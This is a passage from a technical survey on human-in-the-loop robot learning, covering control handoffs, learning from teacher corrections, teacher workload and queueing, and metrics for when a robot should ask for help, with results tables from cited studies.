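Tang and Zhi tested the method on seven tasks, such as folding a towel and packing objects into a box with a lid. Each policy started from 30 demonstrations and went through two rounds of correction and retraining. They then measured success without human help in 25 trials per task. The table gives averages over the seven tasks, and the last column shows the time the operator spent steering after the first 30 demonstrations.

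| Training | Success | Added operator time |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 demonstrations only | 30.9% | – |
| Ten more full demonstrations | 56.0% | 465.5 s |
| Corrections, manual switching | 68.6% | 179.9 s |
| Corrections, AutoIntervene | 80.0% | 122.9 s |

AutoIntervene did better than manual switching on five of the seven tasks, by 8 to 24 percentage points, and worse on the other two, by one trial in 25 on each. Tang and Zhi suggest that operators who decide when to hand back control often steer for longer than necessary, which adds many steps to the training data that the policy could already perform. The comparison can't confirm this, because the two methods also differed in when the takeovers began.

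The time saving is less certain than the averages make it look. The times come only from successful runs, and they leave out any time the operator spent watching or waiting. For both methods, the published table also lists identical first-round times for two towel tasks, which looks like a copying error.

### Testing the handoff itself

A separate test evaluated the timing of the switches on a task where the robot had to open the lid of a box. In ten runs the box shifted by five centimetres, so the grasp failed, and in ten others nothing went wrong. All methods monitored the same policy. A takeover counted as correct if it came no later than three seconds after the failed grasp, and a handback if it came after the operator had put the box back and guided the gripper to the lid. The first four columns of results cover the runs in which the box shifted.

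| Method | Needed takeovers that happened | Takeovers that were correct | Needed handbacks that happened | Handbacks that were correct | Normal runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoIntervene | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| LazyDAgger | 40% | 100% | 0% | – | 80% |
| RND-DAgger, 5-frame wait | 80% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| RND-DAgger, 30-frame wait | 80% | 16% | 75% | 12% | 90% |
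| AutoIntervene without visual support | 0% | – | – | – | 0% |
| AutoIntervene without action risk | 90% | 100% | 56% | 56% | 0% |

LazyDAgger never returned control to the policy because the operator's recovery movements differed too much from what the policy would have done. RND-DAgger did return control, but it used the same novelty threshold for handovers in both directions, so a small rise in novelty could then switch control back to the operator.

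The last row is the most direct evidence that a handback rule should check the learner's next action. Without action risk, the monitor still detected nine of the ten failures, but it handed control back correctly after only five of those nine. The scene could look normal again before the policy had a suitable action for it.

The comparison with the older methods is weaker evidence. Tang and Zhi adapted both methods to their own robot, and each method interrupted at least 80% of the runs in which nothing was wrong. This suggests that its settings didn't suit this policy. Biré and colleagues had tested RND-DAgger on situations described by a few dozen to a few hundred numbers, and named camera images as future work. Tang and Zhi's test also covers only one step of one task, with the same disturbance each time. Ten correct takeovers out of ten are consistent with a true rate as low as about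 74%.

AutoIntervene also can't detect a goal that the demonstrations left open. If some of the teacher's original carries passed close to the laptop, the memory contains them as successful examples, and these will strongly support a proposal to pass just as close.

### The physical switch

A well-timed switch of control can still make the robot drop what it is holding. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies robot hands that copy the pose of an operator's gloved hand. If the operator takes over with an open hand while the robot is gripping a drill, the robot's hand receives a command to open and drops the drill.

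Their remedy is to copy changes in the operator's hand pose instead of the pose itself. The system records the poses of the operator's and robot's hands at takeover, then moves the robot's fingers only as far as the operator's have moved since. If the operator keeps still, the robot's grip doesn't change. In a test with a bread clip, this reduced the sudden change in the command sent to the robot's hand by 99.8% compared with direct copying. Over ten trials of picking up and placing small parts, operators had to repeat one grasp instead of eight. However, the relative mapping takes some getting used to. Operators pulled the drill's trigger in 8 of 10 trials, compared with 10 of 10 with direct copying.

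Another solution is to keep the operator's controls aligned with the robot. Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, use motorised control arms that follow the policy's commands until the operator touches a grip. Letting go returns control to the policy. The touch sensor also has a form of hysteresis, with different thresholds for touch and release and a short delay, so that a brief finger slip doesn't cause a handback.

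The learner also needs a new plan when it resumes. A policy that issues actions in chunks may still have commands left over from before the takeover, and these no longer fit the scene. The policy in *I3L* therefore plans again from the corrected position. In *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (2026), an AI model takes over instead of a person. The system deletes the leftover commands at takeover and requests a new proposal before the robot's policy resumes. The rescuer in *Body and Soul* (2026) is also a model. It first moves the robot so that the target is visible and within reach, then repeats the instruction for the current stage. After a short trial period, it checks whether the policy is making progress, which can catch a bad handback that looked sound beforehand.

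### Blending the two commands

*BlenDAgger* avoids an abrupt switch by mixing the commands while the teacher intervenes:

executed command = (1 − α) × teacher's command + α × policy's command.

The policy's share, α, is high when the two commands point the same way, the situation is familiar and the teacher pushes gently. It falls when any of these conditions no longer holds.

After five rounds of corrections by the researchers, a policy trained on blended data stowed a can in a cupboard in 70% of 20 trials, compared with 40% for HG-DAgger. On a task with a scoop and a bin of almonds, the rates were 50% and 15%. The robot's commands changed 57% less abruptly at the start and end of interventions. In a study with 14 novices, blending shortened episodes, but the participants didn't find the robot's movement smoother.

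Blending makes it harder for the teacher to tell who is in charge. During interventions, the policy's share of the command averaged 50% for the researchers and 57% for the novices. The paper's formula shows how quickly this share can change. Suppose the arm is carrying the mug in a familiar situation (confidence 0.9), and the teacher nudges it about 26 degrees away from the policy's direction. With a gentle push, at 20% of full strength, α settles at 0.78, so the teacher supplies only 22% of the command. With a push three times as hard, the teacher supplies almost 99%. A teacher who doesn't know this may think the arm is ignoring a gentle correction.

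In simulation, the robot took a median of 0.20 seconds to follow the teacher's command closely, compared with 0.15 seconds under HG-DAgger. With a fixed half-and-half blend, it took 1.15 seconds, during which an arm moving at 30 centimetres per second would cover about 35 centimetres. A designer who chooses blending therefore needs a rule that quickly shifts control to the teacher when the teacher resists.

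People also feel less in control as the robot's share of control grows. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people guide a robot arm to an object with a joystick. When the robot had a larger share, the arm took shorter paths, but participants rated their own control lower. Most didn't notice when the share differed by 10 percentage points between two attempts, but they generally noticed differences of 20 or more.

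Some blending systems also predict which object the person is aiming for and steer towards it. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) notes that the person usually can't see this prediction, and tests displays that mark the robot's predicted target on a screen. BlenDAgger doesn't predict a target, but a similar display of α could help its teacher. The system should also record α at every step, because the executed command alone doesn't show whether the teacher or the policy caused a spill.

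## Learning from what the teacher did

After a takeover, the system has a recording of the whole carry that shows who was steering at each step. HG-DAgger adds only the teacher's steps to the training data. But the teacher also chose to leave the arm alone at every other step. The steps just before the takeover were probably bad, since they prompted it, and the other steps that the teacher left alone were probably acceptable.

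A learner that ignores this can keep needing the same correction. Suppose the arm always passes the laptop on the cramped side, and each time the teacher takes over and steers the mug clear. An arm that trains only on these corrections can learn to copy them perfectly and still choose the cramped side next time, because none of its examples concern that choice. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) constructs a small decision problem in which this happens. The example leaves out the original demonstrations, which HG-DAgger normally keeps and which may show the better route.

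### Expert Intervention Learning

The remedy, Expert Intervention Learning or EIL, first appeared in 2020 in the same group's *Learning from Interventions*. It assumes that the teacher considers some actions good enough, leaves the learner alone while it keeps to them, and takes over as soon as it doesn't. The method gives each recorded step a label and trains a cost function Q(s, a), where s is the situation and a the action:

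- **Good enough.** The learner acted and the teacher left it alone. The cost should be at most a threshold B.
- **Bad.** The learner acted shortly before a takeover. The cost should be above B.
- **Correction.** The teacher acted. The teacher's action should cost less than any other action in that situation.

Training penalises each violation by its size. With B = 0, a bad step with a cost of −0.4 adds a penalty of 0.4, so training pushes its cost up. The learner then always takes the action with the lowest cost.

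The table shows an invented example, labelled by hand, in which an arm carries a mug. The teacher wants the mug to stay at least 20 centimetres from the laptop. The arm brings it closer than that at step 5, but the teacher needs three steps to notice and grab the joystick.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (cm) | 32 | 29 | 26 | 23 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
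| In control | L | L | L | L | L | L | L | T | T | T |
| EIL label | good | good | good | good | bad | bad | bad | correction | correction | correction |
| HG-DAgger | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | copy | copy | copy |
| Sirius weight | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The last row belongs to a method described below. The designer has to choose how many steps before the takeover count as bad. With a window of one step, steps 5 and 6 would count as good enough, and the arm would learn that 14 centimetres is acceptable. With a window of six, it would learn to avoid steps 2 to 4, which were fine. Steps 8 and 9 can be labelled both as corrections and as bad, because the mug is still too close. The arm should avoid these situations but copy the teacher's actions if it ends up in them.

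Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale model car and labelled the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. They chose 15 mainly because the car's controller plans that many steps ahead, so by the time the teacher takes over, the car has usually been on a bad course for longer than a person takes to react.

A person then taught the car to take a sharp right turn. HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions from 223 steps of human driving, fewer than the 311 EIL needed, but its final policy weaved. On a measure of jerky steering, it scored 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for the human driver. The corrections were mostly abrupt swerves, so a learner trained on them learned to swerve. In simulation, EIL needed the least data of all the methods.

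### Weighting the samples

Sirius, from Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, keeps ordinary behaviour cloning but changes how much each step counts. It sorts the steps into four classes: demonstrations, corrections, the learner's steps just before a takeover, and the learner's other steps. The weight of a class is

weight = intended share of the training data / actual share.

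Corrections get an intended share of 50%, steps just before a takeover get 0%, demonstrations keep their actual share, and the learner's other steps get the rest. Suppose 1,000 recorded steps consist of 300 from demonstrations, 100 corrections, 50 from just before a takeover and 550 others. Dividing the intended share by the actual share gives each correction a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each of the other learner steps a weight of 0.2/0.55, or about 0.36.

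In Sirius, the window before a takeover is again 15 steps, but this time because the operator took about two seconds to react. Sirius has the learner copy the steps that the teacher left alone, whereas EIL only requires those steps to be acceptable, so its learner may still prefer another action.

An earlier weighting method, from *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020), puts all steps without an intervention into one class. It is based on the observation that people tend to take over as a robot enters a bottleneck and let go once it is through, so their corrections show where the bottlenecks are and how to pass them. After three rounds of training, Sirius had success rates 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on real robots than the best previous methods. The policy got worse when any class lost its special treatment. Liu and colleagues used a single operator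 for each task, so the results may depend on that person's skill and tolerance for risk.

### Learning a small correction

A designer can also leave the trained policy untouched and learn only what to add to it:

executed action = policy's action + gate × correction,

where the gate is 1 when the correction applies and 0 otherwise. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) compares such a residual policy with HG-DAgger, which retrains the policy itself. *TRANSIC* (2024) learns both the correction and the gate from people's interventions. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025) includes the steps without a correction as examples in which the right correction is zero. Otherwise the robot may apply corrections in places where nobody ever made one.

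*When, Where, and What to Correct* (Singh, Caniot and colleagues, 2026) trains the gate to recognise the five steps before each of the teacher's interventions. In ten runs without a human, this gate opened at some point in every run. A gate trained on the corrections themselves never opened, because during a correction the person has already moved the arm somewhere it wouldn't have gone alone. Opening at some point in a run is an easy test to pass, however, and on one task the gate recognised only 17 of 36 interventions in recordings it hadn't been trained on.

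The corrections also show which way to move. The arm has seven joints, but two or three combinations of joint movements accounted for at least 96% of the squared size of people's corrections. The robot tries small adjustments along those combinations and learns from a task reward which ones work. This raised average success on three precision tasks from 33.3% to 75.0%. When the robot instead applied its own prediction of the human's correction, it succeeded in 11 of 36 trials, one fewer than with no correction. That version could move all seven joints freely, so learning from reward may not explain the whole difference.

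### Comparing methods on the same tasks

Ai and colleagues, whose I3L system includes the touch-sensitive control arms, compared several of these methods on two simulated tasks. Each method collected 100 episodes with corrections over four rounds. The table gives each method's success rates without human help.

| Training | Picking and placing strawberries | Opening a fridge and picking up a radio |
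|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 53.2% | 39.6% |
| 100 more demonstrations | 55.6% | 30.4% |
| Cloning of all recorded steps | 10.8% | 88.0% |
| Residual correction | 46.8% | 19.6% |
| Sirius | 78.8% | 71.6% |
| HG-DAgger | 92.8% | 90.0% |

The simplest filter did best, although on the fridge task its lead over cloning everything was too small to mean much. On the strawberry task, cloning everything did very badly, probably because the policy learned to repeat its own mistakes. The residual policy did worse than the original on both tasks, perhaps because some corrections needed to be large.

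These tasks suit HG-DAgger in one respect, because the corrections it copies are reliable. A person decided when to take over and when to hand back control, but a motion-planning program produced the corrective movements.

### Learning values from imperfect corrections

People's corrections are less reliable. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks, for about 200,000 steps in all. It scored the recordings with a separately trained estimate of how promising each situation and action was. The corrections scored worse than ordinary human demonstrations and often differed from what the robot eventually learned to do, for example because the person preferred to grasp an object from the other side.

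The Q-OIL method uses reinforcement learning, so the robot learns by trial and error from a reward for completing the task. Each step in which the teacher steered earns a small bonus. This encourages the robot to try similar movements without treating them as the right answer, although a weak imitation term also helps early on. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus affects less of the data.

A bonus of this kind could teach the arm to get into trouble on purpose. Suppose staying clear of the laptop has a value of 0.60, while drifting towards it leads to a rescue step with a value of 0.50. A bonus of 0.20 raises the value of the rescue step to 0.70. Reinforcement learning normally values an action by the slightly discounted value of what follows, so with a discount of 0.99, drifting would be worth 0.69, more than the 0.60 for staying clear.

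Q-OIL therefore trains two value estimates. The first uses only the task reward. The second, which guides the robot's choices, adds the bonus for the current step but uses the first estimate for the value of all later steps. Drifting is then worth 0.99 × 0.50, or about 0.50, and the arm stays clear. In simulation, success fell as the bonus grew with a single estimate, but stayed stable with two.

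On real robots, Q-OIL's success rates were 10% to 50% higher than those of other methods, with almost 30% less human effort. With Q-OIL, two robot arms put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 trials. With the same kind of training but no bonus, they never succeeded. When four people supervised simulated robots, Q-OIL outperformed every other method tested, including HG-DAgger.

But Q-OIL needs a correct reward. If the reward covers only delivering the mug upright, a teacher who keeps steering the mug away from the laptop gives the arm a reason to stay clear only until the bonus fades. The method treats a correction as advice on reaching a known goal, so it can't add a preference that the designer left out of the reward. Singh and colleagues' method has the same limitation.

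### When fewer takeovers mean a better learner

Ai and colleagues also had three operators with different amounts of experience teach a robot arm to hang up a mug. Each supervised 25 episodes in each of three rounds, or 225 episodes in total. The share of time under intervention, counted from the start of the study, fell for all three:

| Operator | After round 1 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 16.1% | 11.8% |
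| Second | 34.6% | 19.9% |
| Third | 16.4% | 14.7% |

These running totals understate the change. If the rounds were equally long, the operators' averages for the last two rounds alone were about 10%, 13% and 14%.

The shares alone don't prove that the robot improved, because an operator who gets used to a clumsy grasp would also intervene less. Tests of the robot without help are better evidence. In the main experiments, which covered eight tasks including this one, average success rose from 25.6% to 93.9%, while the time spent steering per episode fell by 72%.

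### Silence and intervention as uncertain evidence

A teacher may leave a bad action uncorrected because they were looking at the coffee instead of the laptop. EIL would label that step good enough, Sirius would copy it, and *Compliant Residual DAgger* would record that it needed no correction. Merker and colleagues found the same ambiguity between indifference and inattention in demonstrations. None of these three methods estimates what the teacher was attending to.

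Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, treat silence as a matter of probability. Their model gives the chance of an intervention as

P(intervene) = Φ(value of the teacher's action − value of the action the teacher expects from the robot − c).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and c is the effort of intervening. The expected action matters because a person usually has to decide whether to intervene before seeing what the robot does. The program learns this expectation together with the policy, and the designer sets c.

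Suppose the robot's next action is equally likely to be fine (equal in value to the teacher's) or bad (2 lower in value), and the teacher correctly predicts which. If c = 1, the teacher's silence raises the probability that the action was fine from 50% to 84%. If the controls are awkward and c = 3, silence raises it only to 54%.

MILE did at least as well as the other methods on four simulated tasks, but the simulated teachers intervened according to MILE's own model, and real people may not. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that a single action's value barely predicted when people stepped in. People intervened when the robot had stopped making progress for a while, which MILE's formula leaves out. The formula also assumes that the teacher is always evaluating the situation, so it doesn't cover a teacher who has looked away.

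Interventions can also mislead. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) cite their earlier finding that people step in sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when a robot looks competent. In their new experiments, the timing of a correction helped a program guess early where the person was trying to move the robot's gripper, but added little to a precise estimate of the goal. Timing might therefore reveal which side of the laptop the teacher prefers, but not the 20-centimetre margin.

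EIL has no way to discount a needless takeover. In one of its tests, the teacher was a program that often gave very different scores to nearly identical situations. Both EIL and HG-DAgger improved quickly at first and then stopped improving.

Sometimes the system should learn the teacher's preferences. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026), 43 people drove a simulator with an assistant that controlled the car's speed. When a driver pressed a pedal, the program moved the start of that input earlier, by up to three seconds, to allow for reaction time. It then averaged the driver's speed with the assistant's to allow for overreaction. The share of time drivers spent intervening fell from 54.68% to 22.97%. Everyone drove with the ordinary assistant first, so practice may account for some of the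 drop.

The program treated accidental interventions as deliberate, and drivers found it irritating to undo what it had learned from them. Schwager and colleagues propose classifying the reason for each intervention and learning only from those that a driver repeats in the same place over several drives. Repetition would filter out accidents at the laptop too, but it can't distinguish a preferred distance from a recurring wobble. After a few takeovers in the same spot, the arm could ask the teacher which it is.

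## What the human teacher can sustain

If the arm asks a question after several takeovers in the same spot, the answer may spare the teacher many more takeovers. The teacher still has to be willing to answer, on top of every other question and takeover that day. Most of the methods so far assume a teacher who is always available, but real teachers get annoyed, lose concentration and need time to switch between jobs.

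### Four arrangements for asking

Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, had 24 people teach simple concepts to Simon, a humanoid robot with coloured lights in its ears. The teachers arranged two paper shapes on a table and told Simon whether the pair was, for example, a house, which meant a pink triangle above a square of any colour. They could also test Simon by asking it to classify a pair. Each person taught under four arrangements:

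- Simon never asked anything.
- Simon asked after every labelled example, by requesting a particular change to the pair, such as a large pink circle at the bottom.
- Simon asked only after an example that taught it nothing, or once it could already classify more than 80% of the possible pairs.
- Simon asked only when the teacher invited questions.

Simon chose each question by keeping a list of the definitions that best fitted the examples and looking for a pair that split them as evenly as possible. If eight definitions remain and four of them classify the pair as a house, either answer eliminates four, and three such questions leave a single definition.

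Without questions, only 6 of the 24 teachers gave Simon enough examples to identify the definition exactly. Simon learned significantly more accurately with all three questioning arrangements, and there was no significant difference among them. However, every teacher began without questions, and each arrangement always used the same concept, so practice or an easier concept may explain part of the gain.

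The arrangements differed more in how they felt to the teacher. Teachers rated who had control on a scale from 1 (completely the teacher) to 7 (completely Simon). With constant questions, the average was 4.46, and teachers felt significantly less in control than under any other arrangement. Some liked this, including one who found it easy because there was no need to think, but others felt bombarded. Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz, in *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, had seen signs of the same problem in a pilot study, where Simon couldn't speak and asked questions by pointing, looking and lighting up its ears.

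When the teachers had to choose between the last two arrangements, two thirds preferred to invite questions themselves. The others preferred to leave the timing to Simon because it took less effort and felt more balanced. But Simon's timing could seem random, and some teachers forgot to invite questions.

Teachers answered a larger share of the robot Simon's questions when it asked constantly than when it asked less often, the opposite of what Cakmak and colleagues had expected. Simon could request a change to only one shape at a time, so it sometimes needed two requests to reach a useful pair, and the first taught it nothing. These uninformative requests were more common when Simon asked less often, and teachers often recognised and declined them. Teachers who had led from the start may also have been reluctant to let Simon interrupt their plan. A designer who cuts the number of questions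 therefore has to check that the remaining ones are worth answering.

### A budget for questions

Each session with Simon covered one concept, but a household robot might ask questions for months. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives such a robot a daily question budget. In the simulation, the robot helps a person from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. over several days. Every hour, it infers what the person is trying to do and then what help they need, and it can ask about either. Once it has used up the budget, it has to act on its best guess.

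The main version learns when to ask from these rewards, where c is the cost of a question:

| | Question needed | Question not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Robot asks | 1 − c | −c |
| Robot acts without asking | −1 | 1 |

If p is the probability that a question is needed, asking earns p − c on average and acting earns 1 − 2p. Leaving aside later steps and the budget, the robot should ask when

p > (1 + c) / 3.

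With an invented cost of 0.2, that means asking when p is above 0.4. Raising the cost to 0.5 moves the threshold to 0.5.

He and colleagues then score each method by its clarification utility, which is accuracy divided by (1 + questions per step). A robot that asks no questions and helps correctly in 60% of steps scores 0.60. If it asks one question every two steps, it needs 90% accuracy to score the same.

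In the simulations, a language model that received two worked examples in its prompt was highly accurate but asked the most questions. The version trained on the rewards above was also highly accurate but asked fewer. It often asked many questions at first, then relied more on what it had learned about the person. Some of the other versions rarely asked and kept acting on doubtful guesses.

These results don't show how large the budget should be, because the simulated people always answered correctly and never got tired of questions. The score also penalizes every question equally, whether the person is resting or busy. Simon's teachers disagreed about who should control the timing, so a fixed budget may suit some people and annoy others.

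### Watching and taking over

A question can often wait until the teacher is free, but a takeover may not be able to wait. In a human-gated system, the teacher has to watch even when nothing is going wrong. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) notes that long passive monitoring can cause fatigue, which leaves people with fewer mental resources for regaining awareness of a situation. This problem gets worse as the learner improves, because the teacher has less and less to do.

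An alert removes the need to watch, but the teacher then needs time to understand the scene. Researchers have measured this time in self-driving cars that sometimes require the driver to take over. Liang and colleagues define takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one collection of 520 published cases, the average was 2.72 seconds, but individual studies' averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Within a study, a minority of drivers typically take much longer than the rest, so an alert timed for the average driver comes too late for many.

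Drivers also need time to regain control of a car after they first touch the controls. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react and another 3.89 seconds to regain control. The second stage took up to 21.2 seconds.

*A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* found that drivers with less time reacted sooner but handled the car more abruptly, because they hadn't had time to take in the traffic around them. In the tests for *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two real cars gave their alerts about half a second before they left the lane, which is less than even the fastest study average in Liang and colleagues' review.

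Drivers may take a very early alert for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues propose predicting how long the particular driver will need and adding a buffer, though this still needs testing.

The main lesson for a robot arm is to stop before calling the teacher. A mug carried at 30 centimetres per second travels 82 centimetres in 2.72 seconds, and more than two metres in the seven seconds that drivers took to react and regain control. If the arm holds the mug still, a slow response delays the task without causing a spill.

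Drivers' exact takeover times probably don't carry over to people teaching robots. A driver already sits at the wheel and knows how to drive, while a teacher at another desk has to switch screens, work out what went wrong and get used to the robot's controls again. A driver may also respond faster because a crash could be seconds away. The effect of distraction is more likely to carry over. According to *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time*, doing something else generally lengthens takeover time, by amounts that vary from person to person.

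Even so, seven seconds is close to the switching cost of about eight at which ThriftyDAgger became less of a burden than SafeDAgger. The driving studies also leave out the time people need to return to interrupted work.

### Three robots and a memory game

Hoque and colleagues tested this kind of interruption. Ten people, some with no experience of robotics or AI, each supervised three robots doing the simulated peg task. Between requests they played a memory game, turning over cards to find matching pairs. When a chime sounded, they switched screens, helped every robot in the queue and then returned to the game. They did not play the game when using HG-DAgger, because they had to watch all three robots.

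Each method ran for 350 time steps. The table gives averages per participant.

| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Robot successes | Pairs found | Share of time spent steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198.0 | 5.1 | – | 67% |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 73% |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 219.5 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 68% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179.4 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 58% |

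Robots using ThriftyDAgger succeeded 80% more often than those using the next best methods, and participants found 58% more pairs than with LazyDAgger. Takeovers averaged about 23 actions, compared with 11 under SafeDAgger, but there were so few of them that the total work was still lower.

HG-DAgger did much worse here than in the single-robot trials, where every attempt assisted by a watching expert succeeded. Participants found it cumbersome to keep track of three robots at once. They rated HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger as more demanding and frustrating than the other two methods. With SafeDAgger, participants complained that the robots kept asking for help in very similar situations and that they could hardly make progress in the game.

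Even with ThriftyDAgger, three robots took up more than half of the person's time. They needed a lot of help partly because the researchers had added random noise to make the task harder, after speeding up the robots' movements had made it easier. A robot with a well-trained policy might request help much less often.

### How many robots one person can serve

The limit depends on how long a robot works before it needs help and how long the help takes. Suppose an arm carries mugs for an average of w = 240 seconds between requests, and each request takes the teacher s = 60 seconds, with 10 for understanding the scene and 50 for steering. One teacher can then serve at most

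(w + s) / s = 5 arms.

If understanding the scene takes 30 seconds instead of 10, the limit falls to four.

This calculation assumes that the arms take turns perfectly, but in practice their requests will sometimes coincide. A standard queueing model covers this case by letting both times vary at random (with exponential distributions) and having the teacher serve requests in order of arrival. With N arms, the teacher is free for a share 1/S(N) of the time, where S(0) = 1 and

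S(N) = 1 + N × (s / w) × S(N − 1).

The table gives the results for the invented times above.

| Arms | Teacher busy | Requests that have to wait | Average wait over all requests | Arms working alone at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 0 s | 0.8 |
| 2 | 38% | 20% | 12 s | 1.5 |
| 3 | 55% | 38% | 28 s | 2.2 |
| 4 | 69% | 55% | 48 s | 2.8 |
| 5 | 80% | 69% | 75 s | 3.2 |
| 8 | 97% | 94% | 195 s | 3.9 |

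With five arms, the average wait for help is already longer than the help itself. Adding three more arms would increase the number working at any moment by only 0.7, because most of the extra arms would be waiting for help. A teacher who also has other work to do should probably supervise two or three arms.

The model's assumption that the arms get into trouble independently is optimistic. Arms that share a policy also share its gaps, so if someone dims the lights, the scene may be unfamiliar to all of them and they may all call for help at once.

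Serving requests in order of arrival works if every arm can wait safely. If one arm is about to drop its mug, the teacher should help that arm first. ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate could be used to rank the requests, but in the user study they were served in order of arrival.

ThriftyDAgger's budget also has to account for the number of robots, since three robots with the same budget make about three times as many requests as one. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the budget could also vary with the teacher's availability, such as by dropping at night. With a lower budget, though, the robots would carry on in some situations where they would otherwise have asked for help.

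### Untrained teachers and the end of teaching

Teachers who can stop whenever they like have to judge how much the robot has learned, and Simon's teachers judged this poorly. When Simon asked no questions, they overestimated its accuracy, which can lead people to stop too early. When it did ask questions, they underestimated its accuracy and often kept teaching after it had found the right definition, so the questions did not save a significant amount of time. Simon could have told them when only one definition was left. That signal would have been reliable in the experiment because the correct definition was always among those Simon considered, but this isn't guaranteed for a real robot.

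In *InterPReT*, Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2026) studied the same decision with 34 people, most of whom had little or no experience of developing AI. The participants taught a program to drive in a racing game. Half gave only demonstrations, which trained an ordinary neural network. The others could also give instructions, such as to stay in the middle of the road. A language model turned the instructions into a small program, and the demonstrations set its adjustable numbers. Participants could retrain and test the driver as often as they liked, and decided when it was finished.

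Both groups stopped at about the same performance on the track used for teaching, with average speed scores of 51.5 for the group that gave instructions and 49.6 for the group that didn't. The group that gave instructions needed 44% less demonstration data. Its drivers also scored 8.1 points higher on ten new tracks and 8.5 points higher from awkward starting positions on the familiar one. This group was more positive when asked how well its drivers would do on the familiar track. The two groups gave similar ratings for new tracks, although the drivers trained with instructions did better there.

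The participants had little chance to judge performance on new tracks, because they could test only on the familiar one, which their bonus depended on. They could have tested awkward starting positions, but the group without instructions still submitted drivers that handled these worse. The researchers excluded one outlier, a participant whose driver was slower than a program that only steers left.

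*InterPReT* leaves the amount of teaching to the teacher. *Easy-IIL* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) fixes that amount in advance and reduces the teacher's work. A person demonstrates the task once and divides the recording into stages. A program called the assistant expert then finds the objects in each new scene and adapts the recorded movement to their positions. It supplies most of the other demonstrations. Later it takes turns with the learner at random, and its share of the turns shrinks each round. The assistant always moves the arm when it is close to an object, where precision matters most. The person steps in only when the task is about to fail.

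On four tasks, this approach needed between a ninth and a tenth as many human actions as the usual methods, while average success rates stayed within four percentage points. Ten people rated the workload in simulation, and five of them also rated it on a real robot. Their average ratings for the four tasks ranged from 25 to 38 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 57 to 82 for the best of the usual methods.

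But the person still has to watch every attempt, and now has less to do in between. Liang and colleagues link this kind of passive monitoring to fatigue. Training took only 30 runs, so the study provides little evidence about a teacher who does this all day.

Those 30 runs were also too few for the learner to overtake the assistant. In simulation, the learner succeeded in 90.0% of attempts on one task and 86.1% on the other, compared with 91.7% and 88.9% for the assistant, which had a single human demonstration. After 80 runs, the learner reached 97.8% and 94.4%. A teacher who watched only the learner, and saw it succeed about nine times out of ten, might reasonably have stopped at 30 runs without knowing that the assistant did at least as well or that more runs would help.

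Only the teacher can say whether carrying a mug past the laptop is acceptable. But before anyone decides teaching is finished, somebody should test the arm with other mugs and starting positions, including some the teacher didn't choose.

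## Testing whether the learner asks at the right time

Testing the arm with new mugs and starting positions shows how often the coffee arrives, but not whether the arm asked for help when it needed to, since an arm that calls the teacher almost every time can have a high success rate.

### What to measure

Suppose an assessor tests two robot arms on the same 100 carrying tasks, first without help and then with a teacher available. Each task lasts 100 steps, and all the numbers are invented.

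| Measure | What to count | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success alone | Carries completed with help switched off | 60 | 60 |
| Success with help | Carries completed with a teacher available | 98 | 95 |
| Requests per carry | All requests, divided by 100 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Teacher's share | Steps that the teacher steers | 87% | 11% |
| Missed requests | Carries that needed help but had no request | 1 | 4 |
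| Needless requests | Carries with a request that the arm would have completed alone | 58 | 6 |
| Late requests | Carries in which a needed request came too late | 1 | 1 |
| Premature handbacks | Handbacks after which the arm soon needed another takeover | 0 | 3 |

Arm A has the higher success rate with help, but it asks almost regardless of whether it needs help. It asked in 97 carries, including 39 of the 40 that it would have failed alone. A random choice of 97 carries would also have caught about 39. Arm B asked in 42 carries, and asked again in three of them after a premature handback. It caught 36 of the failures, while a random choice of 42 carries would have caught about 17.

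Two ratios summarise this. Precision is the share of requests that were needed, and recall is the share of needs that led to a request. Counted by carry, arm A has a precision of 40% and a recall of 98%, and arm B has 86% and 90%. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, combine the two into a score called Ask-F1:

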